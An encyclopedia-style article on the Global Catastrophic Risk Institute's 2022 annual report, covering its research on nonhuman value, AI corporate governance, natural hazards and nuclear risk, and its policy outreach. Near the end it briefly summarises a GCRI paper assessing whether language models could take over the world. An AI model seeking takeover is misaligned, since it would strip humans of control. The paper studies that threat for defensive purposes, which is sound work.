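# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2022 annual report: accomplishments, plans and what followed

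## The institute and its yearly report

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a very small American think tank that studies threats to human civilization, including nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence. Seth Baum, its executive director, and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis. GCRI published a report on its work at the end of each year from 2018 to 2024. GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) came out in December, when a war had put nuclear risk back in the news and a large funder of the field had just collapsed. The institute was also considering whether to do less research and spend more time talking to the public.

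GCRI describes its mission as developing "the best ways to confront humanity's gravest threats", meaning events that could significantly harm or even destroy human civilization at the global scale. This is broader than existential risk, the main concern of many people in the field, which covers only catastrophes that would kill everyone or ruin humanity's prospects for good. Baum once described GCRI's subject in nearly those narrower terms, as catastrophes that could do major permanent harm, but by 2022 the institute was arguing for a wider view. In a review of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's survey of existential risk, GCRI faulted Ord for focusing on only the most extreme scenarios and for his strong belief in the resilience of civilization. The two criticisms are connected, because if civilization recovers less easily than Ord thinks, a disaster that spares most people could still do lasting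 damage.

### Why one institute covers every risk

The case for studying all these threats in one place is that they affect one another. Baum has pointed out that nuclear power helps with climate change but can add to the risk from nuclear weapons, as in the long dispute over Iran's nuclear program. Nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid, and keeping them ready for that purpose could affect the risk of war. Someone who works only on asteroids has little reason to consider the effect on war. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum wrote that siloed work "can even be counterproductive by increasing one risk while reducing another".

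Working on many risks also lets the institute compare them. In December 2021 Baum spent a day answering questions from the public online, and one person asked which risk a group of fewer than ten people could do the most about. He chose nuclear weapons, because the US president alone can order a launch. He put climate change last, because emissions come from so many countries and industries. Baum was drawing on the theory of collective action, which separates problems that one effort can solve, such as deflecting an asteroid, from problems that depend on the sum of everybody's efforts, such as reducing greenhouse gases. But he would not rank the risks by how tractable they are, because he thought that depended too much on the person doing the work and the particular opportunity.

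One worry is that a handful of people cannot be expert in everything. Baum more or less conceded this in the same session, when he said he was less qualified to answer questions about biosecurity and the technical design of safe AI.

GCRI has not spread its time evenly either. In its plans for 2019, it said AI was its largest focus, partly because many of its funders asked for it. All nine publications in GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) concern AI, which Baum attributes to funding from one donor, Gordon Irlam. So although GCRI argues for breadth, it has often depended on money meant for one risk. In 2024 Baum wrote that GCRI had faced an environment that favored targeted work on specific risks over its own agenda, although he took full responsibility for the institute's small size.

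### A project inside a charity

GCRI is legally a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE), a California charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established nonprofit that extends its legal status to a project that has none. The sponsor usually accepts and manages the project's money and handles its compliance and legal oversight under a formal agreement, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). The project can then take grants and tax-deductible donations without setting up its own tax-exempt entity.

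SEE dates from 1994 and has 501(c)(3) status, which exempts it from US federal income tax as a public charity. According to *Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs*, the University of Washington's profile of the charity, the projects SEE sponsors "are not separate organizations" but extensions of its own mission. Under this arrangement, GCRI asks donors to make checks out to SEE and put the institute's name in the memo line.

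The arrangement makes GCRI's finances harder to verify. A project with no separate legal existence would not normally file its own tax return, so outsiders have little to go on besides GCRI's own pages.

### How the four lines of work fit together

GCRI groups its work under four headings: research, outreach, community support and organization development. Outreach means bringing ideas to policymakers, standards bodies, journalists and the public. Community support means advising, mentoring and connecting other people who work on global catastrophic risk.

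Baum explained the logic behind the headings in his December 2021 question session, when someone asked for the three biggest problems slowing GCRI down. He said GCRI does not know the best ways of reducing the risks, so it does research. It cannot take all the necessary actions on its own, so it does outreach to people who are well placed to act and supports the wider community working on the risks. It also lacks the capacity to do more, so it spends time building up the organization.

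Outreach also informs GCRI's research. Baum said that by talking to decision-makers, GCRI learns which questions they would like researchers to answer. In 2021, for example, GCRI's staff were doing more work with AI policymakers and faced a dilemma over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to think across many domains as humans do. Raising the subject with governments might lead them to guard against the danger, but it might also prompt some groups to try to build AGI without adequate safety standards. GCRI interviewed knowledgeable people about when and how to bring it up, and reported at the end of the year that it had not resolved the matter. GCRI's community support also contributes to its research, since some of the people it advises go on to work with it. Four participants in its 2021 advising program were due to present research at that year's meeting of the Society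 for Risk Analysis.

Baum granted that his answer was "perhaps a bit vague", and he skipped the hardest step. GCRI's ultimate goal is to reduce risk, but at nearly every stage that depends on someone else, such as an official who takes up an idea, a company that changes a practice, or a student who stays in the field and does something useful there. Baum said he would never expect governments to respond to catastrophic risks in proportion to their importance, because he rates the risks as more important than most people do. But he thought governments could do more than they were doing, and that a lot of the opportunity lay in helping them work on the risks more skillfully, as well as in persuading them to care.

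### The 2022 report

Baum organized the 2022 report under these four headings. He covers the year's accomplishments under each one, then the plans for 2023 under the same four, and then asks for funds. The 2021 report has the same structure, so a reader can compare one year's plans with the next year's results. Baum made a similar comparison at the end of 2021, when he wrote that GCRI had largely done what it set out to do that year, which "lends some confidence that our 2022 plans will be followed". He opened the 2022 report with the news that the work had taken "an unexpected turn".

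The year began with a series of research projects. In late February Russia invaded Ukraine, creating what GCRI calls a historic nuclear crisis. Extreme weather in many places over the northern summer made climate change a leading news story. In November the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed, which directly affected GCRI's field because the company's philanthropic arm had briefly been a major funder of work on global catastrophic risk. Journalists took an interest in some of the institutions and communities involved. GCRI's *December Newsletter* (2022) also lists the release of new AI systems and the continuing COVID-19 pandemic among the year's events.

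The invasion and the weather relate to the risks themselves, while the fall of FTX affected the people who study the risks and their sources of funding. Baum groups these events because each brought news coverage to the subject when, in his view, very few people in the field were engaging the public. This is why he was interested in having GCRI do more public engagement. He gives no figures for the shortage, which is an insider's judgment about a small field, though he was well placed to make it.

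GCRI first published its 2021 report as "Summary of 2021-2022 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising" and later renamed it. The two years in the title referred to work done in 2021 and plans for 2022, so someone looking for GCRI's 2022 work can easily open the wrong report. The confusion matters most for AI corporate governance, meaning the ways in which people inside and outside a company influence how it develops and uses AI. GCRI's two publications on that subject are a paper in the journal *Information* and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Both appear in the 2021 report and not among the new publications Baum lists for 2022.

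The reports also use "this year" loosely. GCRI lists 13 talks for 2022, newest first, starting with a panel on 12 December. The last two must date from December 2021, judging by their place at the bottom of the list, and presumably came too late for the previous report.

GCRI has since launched a new website at gcri.org and expects the older site, which hosted the 2022 report, to go inactive soon. Baum was still GCRI's executive director in July 2026 and was writing about democracy and war as well as AI (Baum, 2026).

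### What a list of outputs can show

Most of what Baum reports for 2022 can be counted, such as publications, talks, conversations and introductions. Outsiders can check much of it, including whether a journal published a paper. The totals are a rough measure of output, though, because they count different kinds of publication equally. GCRI reported nine new publications for 2021 and nine for 2022. Six of those from 2021 appeared in academic journals (one of them a short comment), and the others were a technical report, a conference paper and a forum post. Four of those from 2022 appeared in journals, counting the review of Ord's book. The other five were a chapter in a forthcoming book, an article for BBC Future, an article for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, and two forum posts.

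That does not necessarily mean the year was worse. An article for the BBC may well have reached more people than any of the journal papers, and it was arguably a better use of time in the year of the Ukraine war. But the count of nine is not enough to judge whether the year was better or worse. The count is also inexact, because two of the four journal papers, on natural catastrophes and on refuges from pandemics, are dated 2023 in Baum's own list of publications.

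GCRI says that its research in 2022 focused heavily on AI risk and related ethics, but Baum mentions AI in his description of only one of the nine publications, a survey of the ways in which people value nonhuman things for their own sake. Delay is the most likely explanation. Several projects were still under way at the end of the year, including AI projects that Irlam had funded in late 2021, and academic papers often appear long after the research is done.

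The effects of GCRI's work are even harder to judge. Baum describes its part in drafting an AI standard as "oriented toward encouraging" the drafters to deal properly with catastrophic risks. This states GCRI's aim, but he does not claim that anyone changed the text as a result. In the 2021 report he did call one piece of outreach successful, Barrett's early work with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the result he gave was that Barrett had received more funding to continue. The funding shows that a donor was impressed, which is worth something, but it does not show that the work made AI safer.

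Nobody can observe whether the risk of global catastrophe went down. In the 2021 question session, someone asked Baum which statistic about catastrophic risks he would most like to broadcast. He said he had no good answer because the field has so few statistics, as there have been no earlier global catastrophes to provide them. Every organization in the field has this problem, which leaves donors with little to judge by except the quality of the work and the plausibility of the explanation for how it lowers risk.

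Baum is writing partly for donors. He is describing his own institute, cites no outside evaluation of it, and ends by asking for contributions. As one would expect, he mostly presents the year favorably, reporting "steady progress" in every area. The passages that don't help the appeal deserve more trust. In the 2022 report, Baum says that the team is about to get smaller and that GCRI has made no definite decision about its new direction. Two years later, GCRI disclosed that it had considered disbanding, in a report that used the plainer heading "Outputs" instead of "Accomplishments".

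## Research on AI ethics, AI companies and other risks

GCRI's 2022 publications include work on natural hazards, pandemic refuges, nuclear war, climate change, life in space and the moral value of nonhuman things. The article on nonhuman value grew out of earlier work on AI ethics, so it is the closest of these to the AI research that GCRI said it had concentrated on that year.

Delay probably explains why so little of that research had appeared, but the wait for a journal to print an accepted paper can't be the main cause, because GCRI seems to count papers well before then. It listed the short comment by Baum and Owe (2023), *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, among its publications for 2021. Any delay would have to come earlier, while the staff were still doing the research or waiting for reviewers. At least one AI paper, GCRI's two-page *From AI for People to AI for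 the World and the Universe*, is also missing from both lists. It came out in a journal issue of April 2023. The staff may also have done less on AI than they expected once the war in Ukraine began.

### Ways of valuing nonhumans

Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, surveyed how things other than humans might have intrinsic value, meaning value for their own sake rather than for their usefulness. Andrea Owe was GCRI's ethicist, and Mark Coeckelbergh is a philosopher at the University of Vienna. All three reject the view that only humans have intrinsic value, but they spend little time arguing against it. They wrote mostly for readers who already agree and want to know the alternatives.

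They divide the alternatives in two ways. One separates natural things, such as animals and forests, from artificial things, such as artworks and computers. They treat this division as a convenience, since humans have bred or altered so much of nature that the boundary is blurry, but it helped them find gaps in the research. For instance, philosophers have written a great deal about the value of natural ecosystems but hardly anything about artificial ones, such as the software and hardware that digital life forms would need to live.

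The other division is between subject-based and object-based moral theories. A moral subject is a being that can hold moral views. On a subject-based theory, what is right depends on what some group of subjects values, so anyone using the theory has to decide whose views count, how to find out what they are and how to settle disagreements. Democracies do this by letting adult citizens vote and counting the votes. On an object-based theory, some things are good or bad no matter how many people care about them. A follower of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham might hold that suffering is bad and that anyone who disagrees is wrong.

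Owe and colleagues discuss six kinds of things that philosophers have thought valuable in themselves: life, wellbeing, species, ecosystems, diversity and aesthetic quality. They also coin the word "omnism" for the idea that more or less everything has intrinsic value. They note that if everything had equal intrinsic value, there would be no reason to prefer one state of the world to another, although philosophers who hold such views generally give more weight to complex things.

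Subject-based theories have two layers of value. The more basic layer is satisfying the subjects' views, whatever those are. The second is the things the subjects value. If one person values ecosystems and another values handkerchiefs, both ecosystems and handkerchiefs get some moral standing. Nonhumans can therefore matter either because they are subjects themselves or because some subject cares about them.

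### An ecosystem that nobody values

Suppose engineers tell a powerful AI to work out what humans value, add it up and act on the result. The AI has to decide whether to approve a mine that would destroy a community of microbes living in rock deep underground. Nobody has any use for the microbes or cares about them for their own sake.

On a subject-based theory that counts only humans, the ecosystem has no value at either layer, because destroying it goes against no one's views and no one values it. The AI should therefore approve the mine even if the benefit is tiny.

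Counting more kinds of subject could change the answer. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston argued that every living organism values its own life, whether or not it can think. On this view, the microbes would have something like a vote, though a human or a machine would have to cast it for them. But Owe and colleagues point out that with a wider electorate, people could mass-produce digital beings, which might then outvote humans and every other living thing.

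Ecocentrism is the object-based theory that ecosystems have intrinsic value. For an ecocentrist, losing the microbes' ecosystem is bad even though it bothers no human. On this view, the AI does harm by faithfully following the wrong instruction from its engineers. Other object-based theories protect the ecosystem less well. If only pleasure and suffering matter, and microbes feel neither, the AI can still approve the mine. If life is what matters, each microbe counts, but the ecosystem they form does not.

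Object-based theories also have a practical weakness. Owe and colleagues concede that a moral theory with no supporters is arguably irrelevant, and if nobody values ecosystems, nobody will build an AI to protect them. If the engineers were the only ecocentrists in the world and wrote their view into the AI, they would be imposing their values on everyone else, which adding up everyone's views was meant to avoid.

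Most people value much of nature. Owe and colleagues cite one survey in which only 4 percent of Swedish adults gave animal welfare no intrinsic value, and another in which 81 percent of US residents thought wildlife had intrinsic value. An AI that added up human values would therefore probably give some weight to elephants and rainforests. The choice of theory matters more for things that few people think about, such as microbes, lifeless planets and digital life.

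### Nonhumans in AI ethics

Owe and Baum (2021), in *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, argued that people working on AI ethics usually ignore nonhumans and should stop. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021), they found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, 40 of 45 projects to build AGI, and 38 of 44 chapters of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. The handbook's few exceptions discussed whether AI itself deserves moral concern and gave no dedicated attention to other nonhumans.

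Owe and Baum took no position on which nonhumans matter or how to weigh them against people. GCRI presents *Nonhuman Value* as the follow-up that lays out the options. Neither paper gives engineers a rule to apply. In the short paper on "AI for People", GCRI suggests that computer scientists study proxy schemes, in which someone represents beings that cannot state their own values. Most existing methods have the AI infer values by observing its subjects, which works poorly for nonhumans such as forests.

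In 2022 Baum presented these ideas to people interested in value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. In February he gave a seminar called "Nonhuman-compatible AI" to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. In April he spoke to Berkeley's effective altruism group on "Limits of the value alignment paradigm". Owe gave a talk on AI and the environmental crisis to a Swedish research center, and another on "deep green ethics" and catastrophic risk. GCRI does not report how the audiences responded.

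In Baum's December 2021 question session, one participant doubted that this work is needed yet, expecting people to develop strong AI first and then figure out what to do with it. The participant was more optimistic about the decisions people would make once they had strong AI, and thought the period after its arrival mattered more morally than the period before. Baum replied that by then it could be too late. He granted that waiting might work in some scenarios, such as a "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would settle its values before doing anything irreversible. But he said that other futures are possible, and that even in these scenarios the outcome could depend on how people set things up at the start. He added that ethics also matters for weaker AI, for example in environmental and military uses.

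The urgency of this work depends on whether people will be able to correct an AI's values after they start using it. If they can, someone can speak up for the microbes later, but an AI that acts quickly and on a large scale may finish the mine before anyone does. Baum did not show which is more likely. But a few philosophers cost very little, so even a modest chance that early choices will last seems a good enough reason to start now.

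### Who can influence an AI company

GCRI also studied the companies that build AI. Its 2020 survey had found that companies ran 45 of the 72 active AGI projects. In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) describe who can influence such companies and how. They reject the idea that a company should aim only at profit for its shareholders, but otherwise leave open what the public interest is. They cover three kinds of actor inside the company (managers, workers and investors) and six outside it.

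| Actor | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set policies, reviews and ethics boards | Published principles may change little in practice |
| Workers | Shape designs, leak information, sign letters, walk out | Managers can fire them; they lose leverage if AI skills become common |
| Investors | Vote on resolutions, replace the board, sell shares | Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Facebook |
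| Partners and competitors | Set contract terms or a good example; insurers can demand safeguards | The biggest AI companies often dictate terms |
| Industry consortia | Develop shared practices and standards | They may lobby against the public interest |
| Nonprofits | Do research, campaign, build coalitions | They lack money, and some may take it from AI companies |
| The public | Choose products, protest, vote | The issues are complex, and switching products is hard |
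| The media | Investigate and publicize problems | Newsrooms are short of money and AI expertise |
| Governments | Regulate, tax, subsidize, buy AI systems | Enforcement is expensive and often weak |

Cihon and colleagues think the best results often come when several of these actors push for the same change. One of their main cases is the sale of facial recognition software to the police. Two researchers, from Microsoft and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published evidence of bias in such software. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a nonprofit, tested Amazon's version and campaigned against its sale to governments. Hundreds of Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling to law enforcement, but it continued. In 2019 shareholders proposed banning sales to government agencies, and in 2020 they proposed an independent study. Amazon tried to prevent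 a vote, but the US financial regulator stopped it. Both proposals failed.

In May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and huge protests followed. IBM then announced that it would no longer sell facial recognition to law enforcement, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped soon after.

Research and campaigning before the protests had failed, but Cihon and colleagues suggest that they may have helped the protests succeed. This is plausible, because the protests were mainly about police violence and someone had to connect that to software. Still, nobody can say what Amazon would have done without the campaign. Cihon and colleagues also acknowledge that their cases are partly a convenience sample, and they do not try to rank the nine actors or measure how often each succeeds. Worker protests had mixed results in their examples. Google pulled out of Project Maven, a US military project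 to analyze drone video, after a leak to the press and a letter signed by more than 3,000 employees, but Amazon refused when about 6,000 employees asked it to stop using AI for oil extraction.

A more serious limitation for GCRI is that outside actors may have the least influence over the kind of AI that worries it most. The public and the media mostly notice AI systems once companies have released them, but Cihon and colleagues suggest that advanced AI may first appear in basic research, which outsiders rarely see unless someone leaks it.

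*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) also wrongly states that corporate researchers publish more AI papers than academics. Academics publish substantially more, as GCRI acknowledged in an October 2021 correction on its web summary of the paper. The error doesn't undermine the paper's argument, which depends on what companies build and sell.

At the end of 2021, GCRI planned to make AI corporate governance a new direction for its outreach in 2022. The 2022 report lists no outreach under that name and does not explain why. Baum and Owe were helping to draft an engineering association's standard on how organizations govern AI, a similar subject, but they were already doing that in 2021. The war changed GCRI's year so much that it may well have taken up the time intended for this outreach.

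### Natural hazards and refuges

Many people who study catastrophic risk think natural hazards are a minor part of it. Humans have lived through about 200,000 years of asteroids, eruptions and disease, so the chance that nature will wipe them out in any given year must be small. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, sets out this argument in numbers before attacking it. One formula for events that have never happened puts the yearly probability at 1/(3*n*), where *n* is the number of years without the event. For 200,000 years, this comes to about 2 in a million per year, or 0.2 percent per thousand years. Nuclear weapons had existed for only 77 years when Baum was writing, so the same formula gives about 4 in 1,000 per year, more than two thousand times as high. (Any 77-year-old invention that has not killed everyone would get the same figure, however harmless it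 was.)

Baum thinks people have drawn too much from the calculation, though he does not dispute the arithmetic. The calculation assumes that the risk has stayed constant. Asteroids may arrive at about the same rate as before, but the world they would hit is very different. Solar storms are the clearest example. They mainly damage technology such as power grids, pipelines and satellites, so they posed almost no danger for most of human history, according to GCRI's web summary of *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*. They could seriously threaten a civilization that runs on electricity.

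The 200,000-year record covers only the avoidance of extinction, and Baum is also worried about the collapse of civilization. Civilization in any form is only about 10,000 years old, and using that number in the formula gives a yearly chance of collapse of about 3 in 100,000, 20 times the figure for extinction. Even the 10,000-year record is probably less informative than this calculation assumes, because today's global civilization is far younger and works very differently from earlier ones.

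How much this matters depends on how bad a collapse would be compared with extinction. Baum defines the moral weight of a catastrophe as the expected loss of long-term value it would cause, divided by the loss from extinction. In the long run, a catastrophe with a weight of 1 is as bad as extinction, and one with a weight near 0 hardly matters. He doesn't settle on a value for collapse. Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom think survivors would very likely rebuild, which would make the weight small, but Baum and his coauthors were less hopeful in a 2019 paper. If Ord and Bostrom are right, the case for neglecting natural hazards remains fairly strong for people who care mainly about the distant future. For anyone who also cares about people alive today, a collapse would be terrible whether or not survivors rebuilt.

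Baum reviews six natural hazards and finds that pandemics, asteroids and other near-Earth objects, and solar storms could each pose a large risk. Early humans lived in scattered groups that a single disease would have struggled to reach, but modern transport has removed that protection. An asteroid too small to kill everyone could still bring down civilization, or a government could mistake the explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Baum considers exploding stars too rare to worry about, and he thinks human emissions now far outweigh natural climate change. He is unsure about volcanoes. He shows that a popular reason for dismissing natural risks is weak, but he does not show that the risks are large, because he does not fully quantify any of the six.

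A refuge is a place that keeps its inhabitants safe while a catastrophe happens elsewhere. For their paper on pandemic refuges, GCRI's researchers studied China and Western Australia, where COVID-19 spread very little during the pandemic's first two years. The two places differ greatly in geography, politics and population density, but both had centralized political systems, the ability to isolate themselves and a strong desire to keep the virus out. GCRI suggests that these shared features help identify places that could serve as refuges in future pandemics, and perhaps in other catastrophes. Two successes are weak evidence for that, since another place with the same features might have tried to keep the virus out and failed. But they show that a refuge can hold a very large population.

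### Ord's book, space, war and climate

GCRI's review of *The Precipice* covers some of the same ground as the paper on natural risks. It praises the book's depth, scholarship and readability, but criticizes Ord's focus on extreme scenarios, his faith in civilization's resilience and his use of quantitative risk analysis. GCRI does not oppose quantification in general, and its BBC Future article that year, prompted by the invasion of Ukraine, was about how to quantify the risk of nuclear war.

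The two publications on space differ somewhat in outlook. In its article for the Royal United Services Institute, GCRI warns that governments and companies are now setting the pattern for human activity in space and may carry wasteful habits there. The book chapter is much more ambitious, making an ecocentric case for human civilization to establish flourishing ecological communities across the universe. Some environmental philosophers would object. *Nonhuman Value* itself includes the view that lifeless landscapes on other planets are valuable as they are, and filling them with life would destroy that value.

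The forum posts are more practical. The post on climate change explains which activities reduce emissions effectively and how climate change relates to other catastrophic risks. The post on Ukraine covers the risk of nuclear war and the changing geopolitical situation, and advises donors and people who want to prepare themselves.

### AI papers since 2022

GCRI has since published two more substantial papers on AI. The first, published in July 2024, sets out a seven-part framework for judging whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could take over the world. The models of the time fell short on all seven parts. GCRI recommended continuing to check future models against the same criteria. That recommendation now seems the most useful part of the paper, because AI has changed so much since mid-2024 that the original verdict is out of date. Baum (2026) lists several newer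 commentaries on AI risk but no repeat of the seven-part assessment. He still thinks an imminent takeover is unlikely, though he sees "some worrying uncertainty".

The other paper returns to AI systems that follow the combined values of society. GCRI compares them to democracies and warns that both can be manipulated. In the microbe example, a mining company might run a campaign to change what people value, or lobby to influence whose values the AI counts. An object-based theory would not entirely solve this, because someone would still have to choose the object, and the company could lobby that person instead.

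Either paper might have come out of the AI projects that Irlam funded in late 2021, but GCRI does not name a donor in its summaries. The paper on manipulation is more likely to have done so, because it continues GCRI's earlier work on AI ethics. GCRI probably did not plan the takeover paper in that form in 2021, before the rise of chatbots made people worry that a takeover might be close.

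## Outreach to policymakers and the public

In 2022 GCRI tried to get catastrophic risk into three AI documents: a US agency's guidelines, an engineering association's standard and a White House research plan. It also spent part of the year talking to the public about the war in Ukraine, and by December Baum thought it should probably do much more of this kind of work.

### Three documents on AI

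The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, was writing an AI Risk Management Framework. This voluntary guidance covers how organizations that build or use AI should identify, measure and manage its potential harms. Barrett, then GCRI's director of research, started working on the framework at the beginning of 2021. He later led a joint effort by several organizations to get NIST to address catastrophic risk properly.

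In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), Barrett and three coauthors told NIST that developers should consider how people might misuse a system or put it to unplanned uses, include the possibility of catastrophe in their risk assessments, and report what they find.

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In it, NIST advises organizations to safely stop developing and using any AI system that presents a catastrophic risk until they can manage the risk. The advice is strong but voluntary, and NIST explains little about how to tell whether a system is that dangerous. Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley later wrote a supplement with more detailed guidance for general-purpose AI. In July 2025 the Trump administration called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but not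 to catastrophic risk.

GCRI can claim only part of the credit. Irlam's grant to GCRI funded Barrett's first work on the framework, and GCRI thanked Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, for helping to make it possible. Barrett then continued with new funding as a fellow at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and an analyst at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on existential risk. By 2022 Baum was describing GCRI's role as "supporting" the effort.

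The UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity also claims some credit. Its *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report* says that research from the center's AI program "has informed regulation like the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", although the framework is not regulation. GCRI names no passage that NIST changed because of Barrett, but the final text is at least consistent with what he asked for. GCRI also helped start work that other organizations then housed.

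Baum and Owe belonged to the expert working group drafting P2863, an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) recommended practice for how organizations govern AI. They wanted it to cover catastrophic risks and nonhumans, and in 2022 Baum also sought to include environmental issues. Membership gave them a more direct say over the wording than written comments would have, though they still had to persuade the other members. IEEE recommended practices are advisory, and the P marks a draft that IEEE has not yet approved. GCRI planned to stay involved in 2023, although Owe was leaving. It mentions no finished text in its 2022 or 2024 report.

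GCRI had the smallest part in the White House plan. The Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments as it updated the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, which sets priorities for federally funded research. A law that took effect at the start of 2021 (GCRI dates it a year too early) calls for regular updates. GCRI sent a response, but Baum does not say what it recommended. In the May 2023 update, the office acknowledged existential risk from AGI as a long-term concern. But the first edition, from 2016, had already discussed the long-term safety of AI that can improve itself, so the topic would probably have appeared without GCRI's response.

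### Whether to tell governments about AGI

GCRI began 2022 still unsure how much to say about AGI in its outreach. The question is especially hard with governments because, as GCRI pointed out, they both develop and regulate AI. An official who comes to believe that AGI is possible might write safety rules or fund a military program to build it first.

GCRI found from its interviews that whether to do outreach about AGI depends on how people expect AGI to arrive and how they think governments behave. If AGI is decades away and few officials have thought about it, keeping quiet might delay a race. But if companies are already racing, keeping quiet mostly leaves regulators uninformed.

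GCRI planned to return in 2022 to the question of whether to draw attention to AGI, but Baum does not mention it in that year's report. The war may have taken up the time. GCRI may also have reached a view and kept it private, since a group worried about drawing attention to AGI has little reason to publish its thoughts on the question.

By then the decision was no longer entirely GCRI's, because officials were going to hear about advanced AI whatever the institute did. OpenAI released ChatGPT shortly before the 2022 report came out. In 2023 the US Senate held a series of forums on AI, three of which focused significantly on catastrophic risk, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety.

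GCRI could still choose what to emphasize, which matters because a warning about how dangerous AI might become also draws attention to how powerful it might become. This problem is harder to manage when speaking to the public, because a researcher can choose which officials to brief but can't control who reads a newspaper article. Baum did not address this problem when he argued for more public outreach.

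### The case for speaking to the public

The field had grown but still had few public voices. Baum saw a particular need for people who could explain how major events relate to catastrophic risk and suggest constructive ways to reduce it. He thought having more of them might motivate more people to act. GCRI seemed well suited to this work because it studies all the risks and can switch between them as the news changes. Baum also thought its staff might be able to explain the ideas in terms a wide audience could understand.

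GCRI has more to offer on questions that involve several risks at once, such as how a war affects work on climate change, or how worried people should be about nuclear war compared with other dangers. A journalist who only wants to know about Russia's nuclear forces can call a specialist.

Baum's main evidence was GCRI's own work on Ukraine. His BBC Future article appeared two weeks after the invasion. In a longer post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 March, he described what he was doing himself about the immediate risk. GCRI also published a series of analyses on social media and discussed them with journalists. In October, Baum gave an online talk on Ukraine and nuclear war at an effective altruism conference.

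GCRI could evidently respond quickly, but it doesn't report how many people read its analyses or whether journalists used them. Its talks didn't reach much of the general public either, since most of the 13 it lists were for researchers, students or effective altruism groups. Only the October talk was about Ukraine. The latest was a panel at Columbia University on whether people could thrive on Mastodon, a social network that competes with Twitter, which suggests Baum was thinking about where public discussion might take place.

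Public writing was also less of a new direction than the 2022 report suggests. Baum wrote about Ukraine and nuclear war in *The Huffington Post* in March 2014. His *Publications* lists 15 commentaries from 2015 alone, ten of them in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other threats. He wrote far fewer pieces for the public over the next few years, so in 2022 he was partly returning to public writing.

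Baum deliberately left GCRI's plans for 2023 open-ended. He wrote in one place that GCRI "may" spend a larger share of its time on outreach, and in another that he expected the share to become significantly larger. He also warned that a higher public profile has drawbacks, including online harassment. He wanted GCRI to join discussions in popular and social media and to concentrate on practical solutions. It would also continue the NIST and IEEE projects and look for policy work that fitted with its media work.

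### What GCRI published from 2023 to 2026

GCRI did not carry out this plan in 2023 or 2024, judging by the commentaries in Baum's own list.

| Period | Commentaries | Main places of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 15 | *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* |
| 2016 to 2021 | 9 | Various magazines and websites |
| 2022 | 4 | BBC Future, Effective Altruism Forum, *City Limits* |
| 2023 and 2024 | 1 | *The Jersey Journal* |
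| 2025 to 1 July 2026 | 16 | GCRI's own series |

The only piece from 2023 appeared on 9 January and opposed the expansion of a highway in New Jersey. Baum lists no other commentary until 4 April 2025. In that time AI risk, which GCRI had studied for a decade, became a much bigger public issue than ever before.

GCRI contributed to one public controversy in those years through research. For *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, published in 2024, GCRI and the research firm Nemesys Insights surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists on whether the virus came from wild animals or from scientific research. GCRI did the survey because only "an ad hoc mix of experts and commentators" had spoken up until then. A survey like this may suit a research group better than opinion articles, since it gives others in the debate data they can use.

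GCRI called 2023 "a relatively quiet year". It had just lost two of its four staff, which probably explains much of this. According to a summary of GCRI's 2023 report by the Live Forever Club, a website about life extension, GCRI had still wanted to contribute more actively to public conversations about catastrophic risk. It engaged with policymakers, published commentaries and gave public presentations on urban design and climate change. Baum had also written about New York's housing and the climate for *City Limits* in the last days of 2022. These subjects are worthwhile, but writing and speaking about them is very different from explaining a nuclear crisis as it happens.

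Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists two public talks in 2023, one to Yale's effective altruism group and one to Scholars for Society, and none after May of that year. The list omits the Ukraine talk from October 2022, so he may have spoken more often than it shows.

GCRI again planned to make public outreach a priority in 2024, but its 2024 report lists only research and community support and has no section on outreach. Late that year Barrett, who had led GCRI's work with NIST, left the core team for a job at the US Department of Homeland Security, in the part of its cybersecurity agency that deals with national risks. He stayed on at GCRI as a senior adviser.

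Outreach picked up in April 2025, when Baum published four commentaries and the podcast AI and You released an interview with him. Since then he has written regularly on AI, war and democracy. His commentaries on AI cover disagreements among experts, AI strategy under difficult US politics, and the cybersecurity incidents of mid-2026. In an April 2025 article, he was skeptical of the more alarming forecasts because of a theory that language models are "bags of heuristics", meaning large collections of narrow rules of thumb. AI has advanced greatly since then, so the article is better read as a record of the debate at the time than as a guide to current systems.

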